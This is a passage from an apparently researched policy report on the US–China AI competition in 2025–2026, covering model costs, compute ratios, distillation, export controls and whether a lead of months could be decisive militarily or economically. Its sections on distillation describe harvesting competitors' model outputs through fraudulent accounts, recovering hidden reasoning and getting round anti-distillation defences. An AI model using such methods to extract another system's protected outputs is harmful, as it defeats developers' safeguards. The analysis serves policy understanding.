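The most expensive model cost twelve times as much as the cheapest. But one of the two American models cost eleven times as much as the other, and OpenAI's cost only 27 cents more than Alibaba's. The developer's nationality therefore explains little of the difference in cost, which is mostly between premium and budget models. Most of the models succeeded at the task, so it was too easy to show what advantages the premium models offer.

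The price difference between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 needs more explanation, because both are their makers' top models. A customer's bill depends on how many tokens the model uses, how much it costs to run, and how much profit the company adds.

Profit probably explains much of the price difference. Lea says that no Chinese AI developer has a clear path to profitability, and that a price war at home could keep the industry losing money until 2030. Open weights also hold prices down, because any cloud company can offer the same model. If, purely for illustration, 60% of Anthropic's price and 20% of Moonshot's were profit over running costs, the websites would have cost about $19.60 and $9.50 to produce, and the difference would shrink from a factor of four to two.

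Size may explain some of the rest, but Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, and thinks Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from it. Total size is also a poor guide to price. Axios reports that Kimi K3 costs 40% less than Opus 4.8, although Kimi K3 appears to be the larger model. scaling01 estimates that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters.

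The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the Futurum Group, says Chinese developers have made the calculations for attention about ten times simpler (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). That lowers the cost of each token, particularly for long texts. But scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, so it needs more tokens for the same work.

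CAISI made a fairer comparison by looking for an American model about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro and no more expensive per token. The only one was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Whether V4 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the job. If both use the same number of tokens, reading a million new tokens and writing 100,000 costs $2.09 with V4 Pro and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads ten million old ones and writes 200,000 costs $1.19 with V4 Pro and $1.80 with GPT-5.4 mini. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. That advantage is much smaller than the website test suggests. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's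 models worse than American ones on both cost and performance.

The savings are larger at the top of the market. Artificial Analysis paid 68 cents per task for GLM-5.3, 84 cents for Kimi K3 and $2.34 for Opus 5, which scored three points higher. Many customers don't need the higher score, but those who do will pay for it.

### Who uses Chinese models

Some analysts think this matters more than who has the best model. They argue that if most work needs only a good model, software around the world will end up using models from the country that makes them cheap and easy to adapt. Lizzi Lee and RAND both make similar arguments.

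There is evidence for the first step. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all use Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, switched most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. It still uses Anthropic's models for work that customers are waiting for, and its founder says he would use only those if cost were no problem.

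Chinese models overtook American ones in June 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, and received more than 60% of its traffic in July. They also account for 41.4% of generative model downloads on Hugging Face, about five percentage points more than American models.

Both figures overstate China's share of all AI use. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while large companies can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hugging Face counts downloads, and nobody can download the best American models. Among consumers outside China, ChatGPT is far ahead, and Chinese apps trail American ones in Apple's App Store.

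Comparing revenue gives a very different result from comparing downloads. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in all of 2025, and that its revenue had been doubling every year. Low prices make Chinese revenue a poor measure of use, but they don't explain a difference of several hundredfold.

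Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects to counting such successes as progress in the race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, although evaluations consistently put its models behind American ones. In her view, they mistake ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture, and many of the Chinese strengths they worry about have little to do with progress at the frontier.

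She is right about the race to superintelligence. Popularity helps there only if it brings in money or data for building the next model, and a price war leaves little money. But if reaching superintelligence first would not bring lasting dominance, the contest for wide use may matter more, and China is doing much better in that contest than a six-month gap suggests.

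## 2025 to 2026: why ten times less computing power left a gap of months

The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, although American AI companies have ten to twenty times as much computing power. Leading developers increase their effective compute more than tenfold a year, so a tenfold advantage should give a lead of less than a year. Chinese developers have also learned from the outputs of American models and done much of their work on American chips. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that clever methods have made chips less important, though many people draw that conclusion.

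### How much computing power each side has

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same ratio for the top companies in each country, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It credits the figure to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The ratio between countries may differ from the ratio between AI developers, because a country's chips also recommend videos and serve other businesses. The two sources may be describing the same figure, one of them loosely.

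The difference can be larger between individual companies. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are far bigger, but Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of America's technology giants has a greater number of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

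These are estimates, because companies rarely publish their total computing power. Ho tentatively guesses that the overall ratio has changed little over time, and that this is why the gap in months has changed little too. If he is right, the record since 2023 fits the compute premise.

### From a ratio to months

If both sides' effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the earlier formula turns a compute ratio of *R* into

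gap in months = 12 × ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

With computing power growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, *g* is 15, and a 16-fold deficit amounts to about 12 months. If the follower alone got four times as much out of its chips, it would recover about six of those months. A fourfold gain closes half of this gap whatever the value of *g*, because four is the square root of 16.

ChinaTalk reports that the IFP estimated a gap of about 13 months from the same 16-fold ratio, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. That corresponds to a *g* of about 13. The two estimates are close because they assume similar growth, so their agreement is not evidence that the growth rate is right.

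The weak point in this calculation is the rate at which methods improve. The table varies only that rate and keeps the growth of computing power at fivefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | *g* | Gap from a 16-fold deficit | Value of a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 14.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 3-fold | 15 | 12.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 10-fold | 50 | 8.5 months | 4.3 months |
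| 50-fold | 250 | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |

So if methods improve fast enough, the compute ratio predicts the measured gap of about six or seven months without distillation. ChinaTalk adds two months to that gap, on the grounds that American companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. An improvement of tenfold a year would account for all of the resulting gap of nearly nine months, while threefold a year would leave about three months unexplained. Any estimate of how much distillation has helped China therefore depends on the value of *g*.

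*AI 2027* had China three to six months behind the US through 2028. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario, defended this by saying that "it all comes down to compute". A gap of months therefore doesn't surprise people who think chips decide the race.

### How fast methods improve

An Epoch AI essay collects estimates of software progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. An earlier, widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues was about threefold.

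One way to estimate the rate is to track how fast the least compute needed to reach a chosen level of capability falls over time. This estimate often rests on only a handful of models, and one came out at a 30,000-fold improvement a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho and colleagues did this, but they assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than theirs.

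Some of the highest recent estimates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, describe how quickly later models reduce the compute needed to match an existing score. This is the speed of catching up, and distilling the leader's models increases it. These estimates therefore already include some of distillation's effect, and using them as the growth rate in the formula would count that effect twice.

The word "methods" may be misleading too. Tenfold progress every year would come to a factor of a million over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from better training data. The Epoch essay describes this as plausible, although some studies that try to exclude the effect of synthetic data still measure very fast progress.

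Another explanation matters more for the race because it concerns methods that help most at high compute, the kind that Sanderson and colleagues describe. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and co-authors trained an older type of language model, the LSTM, and a modern transformer at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer with thirty times the compute thus got four times as much benefit from the same invention, which increased its advantage from thirtyfold to more than a hundredfold. Most of the gains they found over the years came from two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

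The experiments were small, and Gundlach and co-authors extrapolated the results by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the scale of modern models. If the pattern holds at that scale, inventions of this kind widen America's lead whoever makes them.

### Better methods and copied ones

Ho asks whether each way of making up for a lack of compute helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because a gain that both make leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

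Chinese developers have made real inventions, including the compressed attention and cheaper reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used in V3 and R1. Ho also thinks scarce computing power encourages them to gamble on unusual ideas, because a failed experiment on a huge training run is very expensive. They also have good researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work.

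But developers find better methods by running experiments, and a richer company can run more of them at a larger scale. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho concludes that the richer companies are probably the faster inventors. Even if he is wrong, Chinese companies publish most of what they find, so American companies can use it too.

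Copying takes less computing power than inventing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training of the models it released. A follower that knew in advance which experiments would work could skip the other 90% of that spending, which would be enough to make up for a tenfold deficit. No follower knows that much, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they are evidently finding out a lot for themselves.

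Followers learn a lot from seeing that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Ho doubts that such learning makes up for a tenfold compute deficit, because the follower still has to work out the details and wait for its own training run while the leader moves on. He adds that ideas and researchers travel in both directions.

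ChinaTalk makes a good case that followers have advantages the leader cannot share. American companies pay a premium for new data and for reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic checks). Months later, the sellers offer the same products more widely and at much lower prices. ChinaTalk calls all such savings "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind others. Nobody has measured how much drafting saves apart from distillation.

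### What distillation can do

Only followers can gain from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to rely on reinforcement learning, which is less efficient. American companies now put more than half of their computing power into such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. Followers can train directly on the answers this work produces.

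DeepSeek showed how far this can go by using R1's answers to train smaller models that the Chinese company Alibaba had published. Ho reports how the smaller models performed.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
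| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation reduced the necessary pre-training compute depends on the test. Ho estimates a reduction of a hundredfold or more on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. The smallest model still does well on MATH but badly on the other two tests.

The evidence suggests that distillation gives a several-fold gain across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training method. Ho makes what he calls a weak guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it.

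### The accusations

Distillation is a normal technique. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that OpenAI sells its customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that collect a competitor's outputs in bulk, against its terms and often under false identities.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and mostly sought coding skills. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect its models' outputs and hidden their access behind other companies' services, according to Just Security. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) also cites a report by Google.

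Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. It found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million with Claude in three months, mainly on software engineering and other long tasks.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the advisory names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of how they develop models. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions in July.

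Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai complains that American policymakers have turned a neutral technical practice into a matter of theft and security.

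Anthropic has a stake in its figures, because it competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But there is also evidence from China. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These describe researchers training models on the answers of American models, companies selling software that automates the process, and a government that encourages it. The documents leave little doubt that distillation is common, but they don't show how much it has helped the few companies near the frontier.

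### How many months distillation is worth

The IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which matches the formula. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

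The IFP's fourfold estimate relies on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, whose results ranged from several-fold to a hundredfold or more depending on the test. Fourfold is a sensible reading of that evidence, but twofold or eightfold would be too. With *g* at 15, a twofold gain would be worth three months and an eightfold gain nine. If methods improve tenfold a year, a fourfold gain is worth only about four months.

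There is also a serious argument that people overrate distillation. Examples from a stronger model mostly give the new one a good start. After that, the new model improves through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, where copied answers help little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples. Ho also thinks Chinese developers need their own large-scale reinforcement learning. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write down how they solve problems, and Chinese companies could hire their own experts. On this view, Chinese companies copy because it is cheap, and would keep improving their models without it.

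In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calls the impact of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February "very mixed". Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only so much and does not fully explain China's progress.

These are good reasons to think that Chinese AI would keep improving if the copying stopped, but they don't show that it would improve as quickly. R1-Zero was built on V3, whose training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Without copying, a company would have to pay experts and run more trials with scarce chips, which would take longer. The IFP's estimate is about that lost time, so someone could accept most of the objections and still believe that distillation saves Chinese companies several months.

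The American companies have since begun to test this in practice. In August 2026 they found that Chinese developers could see the reasoning that American models are supposed to hide, and took steps to prevent it. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers now recover hidden reasoning in under 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

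Even 1% of the earlier volume may be enough for some purposes. Ho says that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its conversations with Claude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long on average, it collected more than a trillion tokens. Cutting that by 99% would leave about 12 billion, and 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The remaining text is less useful without the reasoning, but ChinaTalk notes that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can also still see the actions a model takes when it writes software. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely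 to remove the incentive.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Another paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. If he is right, distillation explains why China is close behind the US but doesn't give it a way to get ahead.

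### Where China's chips come from

The US government has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times since January 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

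In January 2026 the administration approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing again told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect its own chip industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said that "every month counts" in the race, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

Chinese companies found other ways to get American chips, and 80,000 Hours describes three of them:

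- This year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits, and used them for AI.
- Smugglers supplied some of the better chips. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.
- Most importantly, they rented. American rules restricted the sale of chips to Chinese companies, but not the use of the same chips in a data centre in another country.

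Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. Most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

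Enforcement can reduce chip smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Smuggling through those two countries had probably been extensive, though some of the lost trade may have moved elsewhere.

China's own chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. Memory is one of the main obstacles, because American rules have kept high-bandwidth memory from China since December 2024, and Chinese factories can't make enough of it. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. For the rest, it depended on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

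Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware had been closing the gap on a range of measures. Nvidia's newest generation has opened it again, at least for single chips. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin:

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion |
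| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory speed, terabytes per second | 4 | 19 to 22 |

Huawei would need 17 to 25 of its chips to do as much arithmetic as one Rubin. It can partly make up for weak chips by linking many together, but the memory shortage makes it hard to produce enough of them. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips anyway, and that work will matter more if supply improves.

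### The rule of November 2026

Renting computing power was the largest gap in the controls. On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Commerce Department's tighter rules apply to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A related measure would put any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm under the same restrictions as its parent. It took effect in September 2025, but the government then suspended it until November 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

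Reports of the first effects came within weeks. Tom's Hardware cites Reuters as saying that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg as saying that data centres in Asia now have spare computing power. The spare capacity is better evidence than the delays, because a company can blame a late model on many things. It suggests that Chinese customers really had been renting a lot of computing power and have not simply carried on under other names. It also complicates the claim by 80,000 Hours that other buyers, mostly American, will take any chip that China does not get. They may well do so eventually, since Amazon says it cannot meet demand, but a data centre in Malaysia needs time to find new customers.

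### How much of China's progress depended on access

80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Without those chips, China would have a third as much computing power, and its deficit would grow from 16-fold to 48-fold. With *g* at 15, that would add about five months to the gap. A fourfold gain from distillation would shorten the gap by about six months, so American chips and distillation together would make a difference of about eleven months, considerably more than the gap that remains.

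| | *g* = 15 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| American chips (3 times the computing power) | 4.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Distillation (4 times the efficiency) | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
| Both | 11.0 months | 7.6 months |

Anthropic likewise attributes China's closeness to loopholes in the export controls and to distillation. It has an interest in saying so, but independent estimates also suggest this. Efficient methods have made good models cheaper for everyone, but there is little sign that they have reduced America's advantage in computing power, because the leading American companies use them too. The figures are too rough to rule out that Chinese methods are somewhat better. A twofold advantage, for example, would narrow the gap by three months, and could easily go undetected because the effect of distillation is so uncertain.

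This supports the claim that compute helps determine who reaches the frontier first. It offers less support for relying on compute to keep others away from the frontier for long, since a 16-fold hardware advantage gave a lead of about a year at best, and American companies lost part of that lead through sales or leaks. Doubling the advantage to 32-fold would add only three months.

The new rule and the defences against distillation will test this explanation, but slowly, because the gap can grow by only a month each month and Chinese companies will keep the chips and data they already have. If both measures work, the gap should grow well past nine months during 2027. If it is still about six months at the end of that year, either Chinese developers have got around the measures or they need American chips and models much less than these estimates imply.

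## 2025 to 2026: whether a lead of months could be decisive

A lead of about half a year would make the United States dominant only if it could use that time to disarm China, to outgrow it permanently, or to speed up its own AI research so much that China could no longer keep up. Disarming China looks out of reach at roughly the present rate of progress, and outgrowing it would take years. Much faster AI research could change both judgements. AI systems did a growing share of that research during 2026, but this has not made the best models improve noticeably faster.

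Pimpale replaces Bostrom's "complete world domination" with a more practical test. A country has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if its leaders would plausibly be willing to do so. A disease that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group such an advantage, but not a democracy, which would never use it. A country could meet this test against China without conquering it, but China, which has nuclear weapons, would have to be unable to retaliate in a way that matters.

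### What half a year is worth

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow AI down. Technology would then advance ten times as fast as usual, so a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. The American atomic monopoly lasted slightly less than that, 49 months, and did not bring dominance. In the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead, the coalition was twenty to thirty years ahead. Six months would be worth that much only if technology advanced forty to sixty times as fast as usual.

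Pimpale expects early superintelligence to produce foreseeable weapons, such as those people would otherwise build in the next twenty to fifty years. At ten times the usual speed, these would arrive over two to five years, and the leader would have each about six months before its rival. Whether a six-month lead is decisive depends on the weapon. An attacker can use a newly found software flaw the same day, but a missile shield takes years to build, and the rival can see it being built.

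### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate even after the worst attack its enemy can launch. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, calls this second-strike capability the central pillar of deterrence. The most direct way to remove that capability is to destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike.

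Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would simultaneously have to prevent the victim from launching on warning (before the first warheads land), track every missile submarine in real time and sink them all within minutes, and find the mobile launchers that China and Russia can disperse during a crisis. AI might help with all of this, by picking out a submarine's faint traces in a mass of sensor data or guiding swarms of drones.

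But the attack has to be almost perfect. Suppose the victim has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all. On average three weapons survive, and those could destroy three cities. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per weapon.

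Finding the submarines is probably the hardest part. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. The only real improvement came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, and that improvement was incremental. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive an attack today. Because the paper covers technologies now in view, it is good evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about a world in which research runs ten times as fast.

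In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues more generally that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps working together and can't be rehearsed. He therefore doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from the many sensors involved may be beyond any possible computer, and that the defender can make the problem as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

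The defender can also change what the attacker has to find. Russia, worried about American missile defences, developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself and might wait on the seabed. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not follow. They could also hide weapons in remote orbits or inside the enemy's own country.

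Fearon says little about how long these countermeasures would take, which matters a lot if the leader is advancing quickly. A government can add decoys or send more submarines to sea fairly quickly, but developing a new kind of weapon takes years. The attacker also needs time, and its task is harder because it must be nearly certain of success, while the defender only has to keep the attacker unsure. A rival six months behind would also have AI nearly as good as the leader's to help with its defence.

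### Missile defence and cyberattack

An attacker that can't destroy every weapon might shoot down the few that survive. AI could help by designing better interceptors and tracking many targets at once. Fearon also considers a perfect shield over a whole country, like the one Ronald Reagan envisioned in his "Star Wars" programme, and thinks it faces even greater obstacles than a first strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and no intelligence can predict a random choice. Decoys are cheap, and the defender has to deal with every one. A perfect shield against missiles also wouldn't stop a bomb hidden in a shipment of drugs, or in an underwater drone released near a port. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

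Hacking looks more dangerous because it might disable many weapons at once. If one flaw in the command system lets an attacker block every launch order, the attacker doesn't need 300 separate successes. Software also needs no factory, so a lead of months could matter more here than anywhere else. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues this in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both attack and defence, and he thinks the first to have it gains a "significant but perishable" advantage, whichever it ultimately favours.

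Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that a cyberattack could leave a country defenceless. Critical systems are often air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks, and an AI system has no reliable way to reach them. Russia has had every reason to use all its hacking abilities against Ukraine but has not disabled the country. Fearon adds that cutting a government off from its weapons would normally be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back. He recommends stricter air gaps and random codes printed on paper.

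These answers have limits, because insiders can carry malicious software across an air gap, and Fearon admits he has no reply to an AI system that can brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge. He compares some of the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it, and he thinks racing to get it would make little sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with such power.

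Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a country cares about. Fearon thinks the first country with much better targeting or hacking could gain in a limited war, and gives the example of China disabling American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The defender would need time to adapt, so a lead of a few months could decide such a war. He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. China taking Taiwan would be a serious defeat for the United States, but it would not give China power over everyone else.

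The AI race could make nuclear war more likely even if AI can't make a disarming first strike work. Rendall and colleagues warn that if governments wrongly believed that it could, they might be quick to fire in a crisis, because each would fear losing its weapons if it waited.

### From ideas to weapons

More intelligence speeds up some work much more than other work. An AI system can search for software flaws or compare thousands of designs as fast as its chips allow. But to turn a design into a weapon, people or robots have to build factories, test prototypes, fix what fails and train the forces that will use it. Fearon points out that each stage involves thousands of small decisions, many of them disputed between organisations with different interests. He suspects that the most important military use of AI will be making a country's arms industry more efficient, which depends at least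 as much on its politics as on its AI.

In war, the enemy's response adds another delay. Weisiger observes that both sides in Ukraine have countered new drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI-guided machines would have to keep replacing them. Its rate of production would then limit what it could do, however capable the machines were. A new system may also have blind spots that nobody discovers until an enemy exploits them.

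Weisiger adds that winning battles is not enough to control a country. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish the governments it wanted. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) applies the same caution to power in general, arguing that a country with artificial general intelligence would still have to find valuable tasks that the system does more cheaply than the alternatives, and that in some fields it might not find any.

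Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories. That would shorten the delay, but existing factories would have to make the first robots, and six months is a short time to do this on a military scale. The physical delays therefore weaken the case that a short lead would be decisive much more than the case that a long one would be. If America kept a lead of several years through a period of very fast progress, it could finish building its weapons before China had the designs.

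### When an economic lead lasts

Even without a new weapon, a country's economy might grow so much faster than its rivals' that they can never compete with it again. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence would have that effect. The model tracks how far a leader is ahead of a follower in technology, AI adoption, and hardware.

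If there is enough hardware and the initial advantages have faded, the core of the model is two equations, given here in simplified notation:

yearly change in technology gap = β × use gap − *a* × technology gap

yearly change in use gap = ρ × technology gap − *b* × use gap

Here β is how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ is how much better AI increases use. The rates at which the two gaps would close without these effects are *a*, mainly because the follower learns from the leader, and *b*, mainly because the leader runs out of new uses. If *a* is positive, a lead lasts and grows when

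β × ρ > *a* × *b*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gap grows without limit. The condition does not include the size of the initial lead, so even a two-year lead disappears in the first case, and even a two-month lead becomes permanent in the second.

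A shortage of chips changes the mechanism, because a country can't use more AI than its hardware can run. The leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on hardware, using more AI and learning from that use. If investment responds quickly to income, this happens when

β × μ > *a* × (*c* − μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income widens the hardware gap each year and *c* is the rate at which that gap would otherwise close. With *a* and *c* at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, the leader pulls away if β is above 0.6. If μ doubles to 0.1, which Sytsma compares to a wartime mobilisation, β only has to be above 0.2. So a chip shortage can protect the leader instead of holding it back.

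Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results for different head starts. Each range in the table covers two sets of runs, one where investment responds slowly to income and one where it responds quickly. A hundredfold gap is always more common when investment responds quickly.

| Head start | Follower tends to catch up | Leader has 100 times the follower's income within 20 years |
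|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

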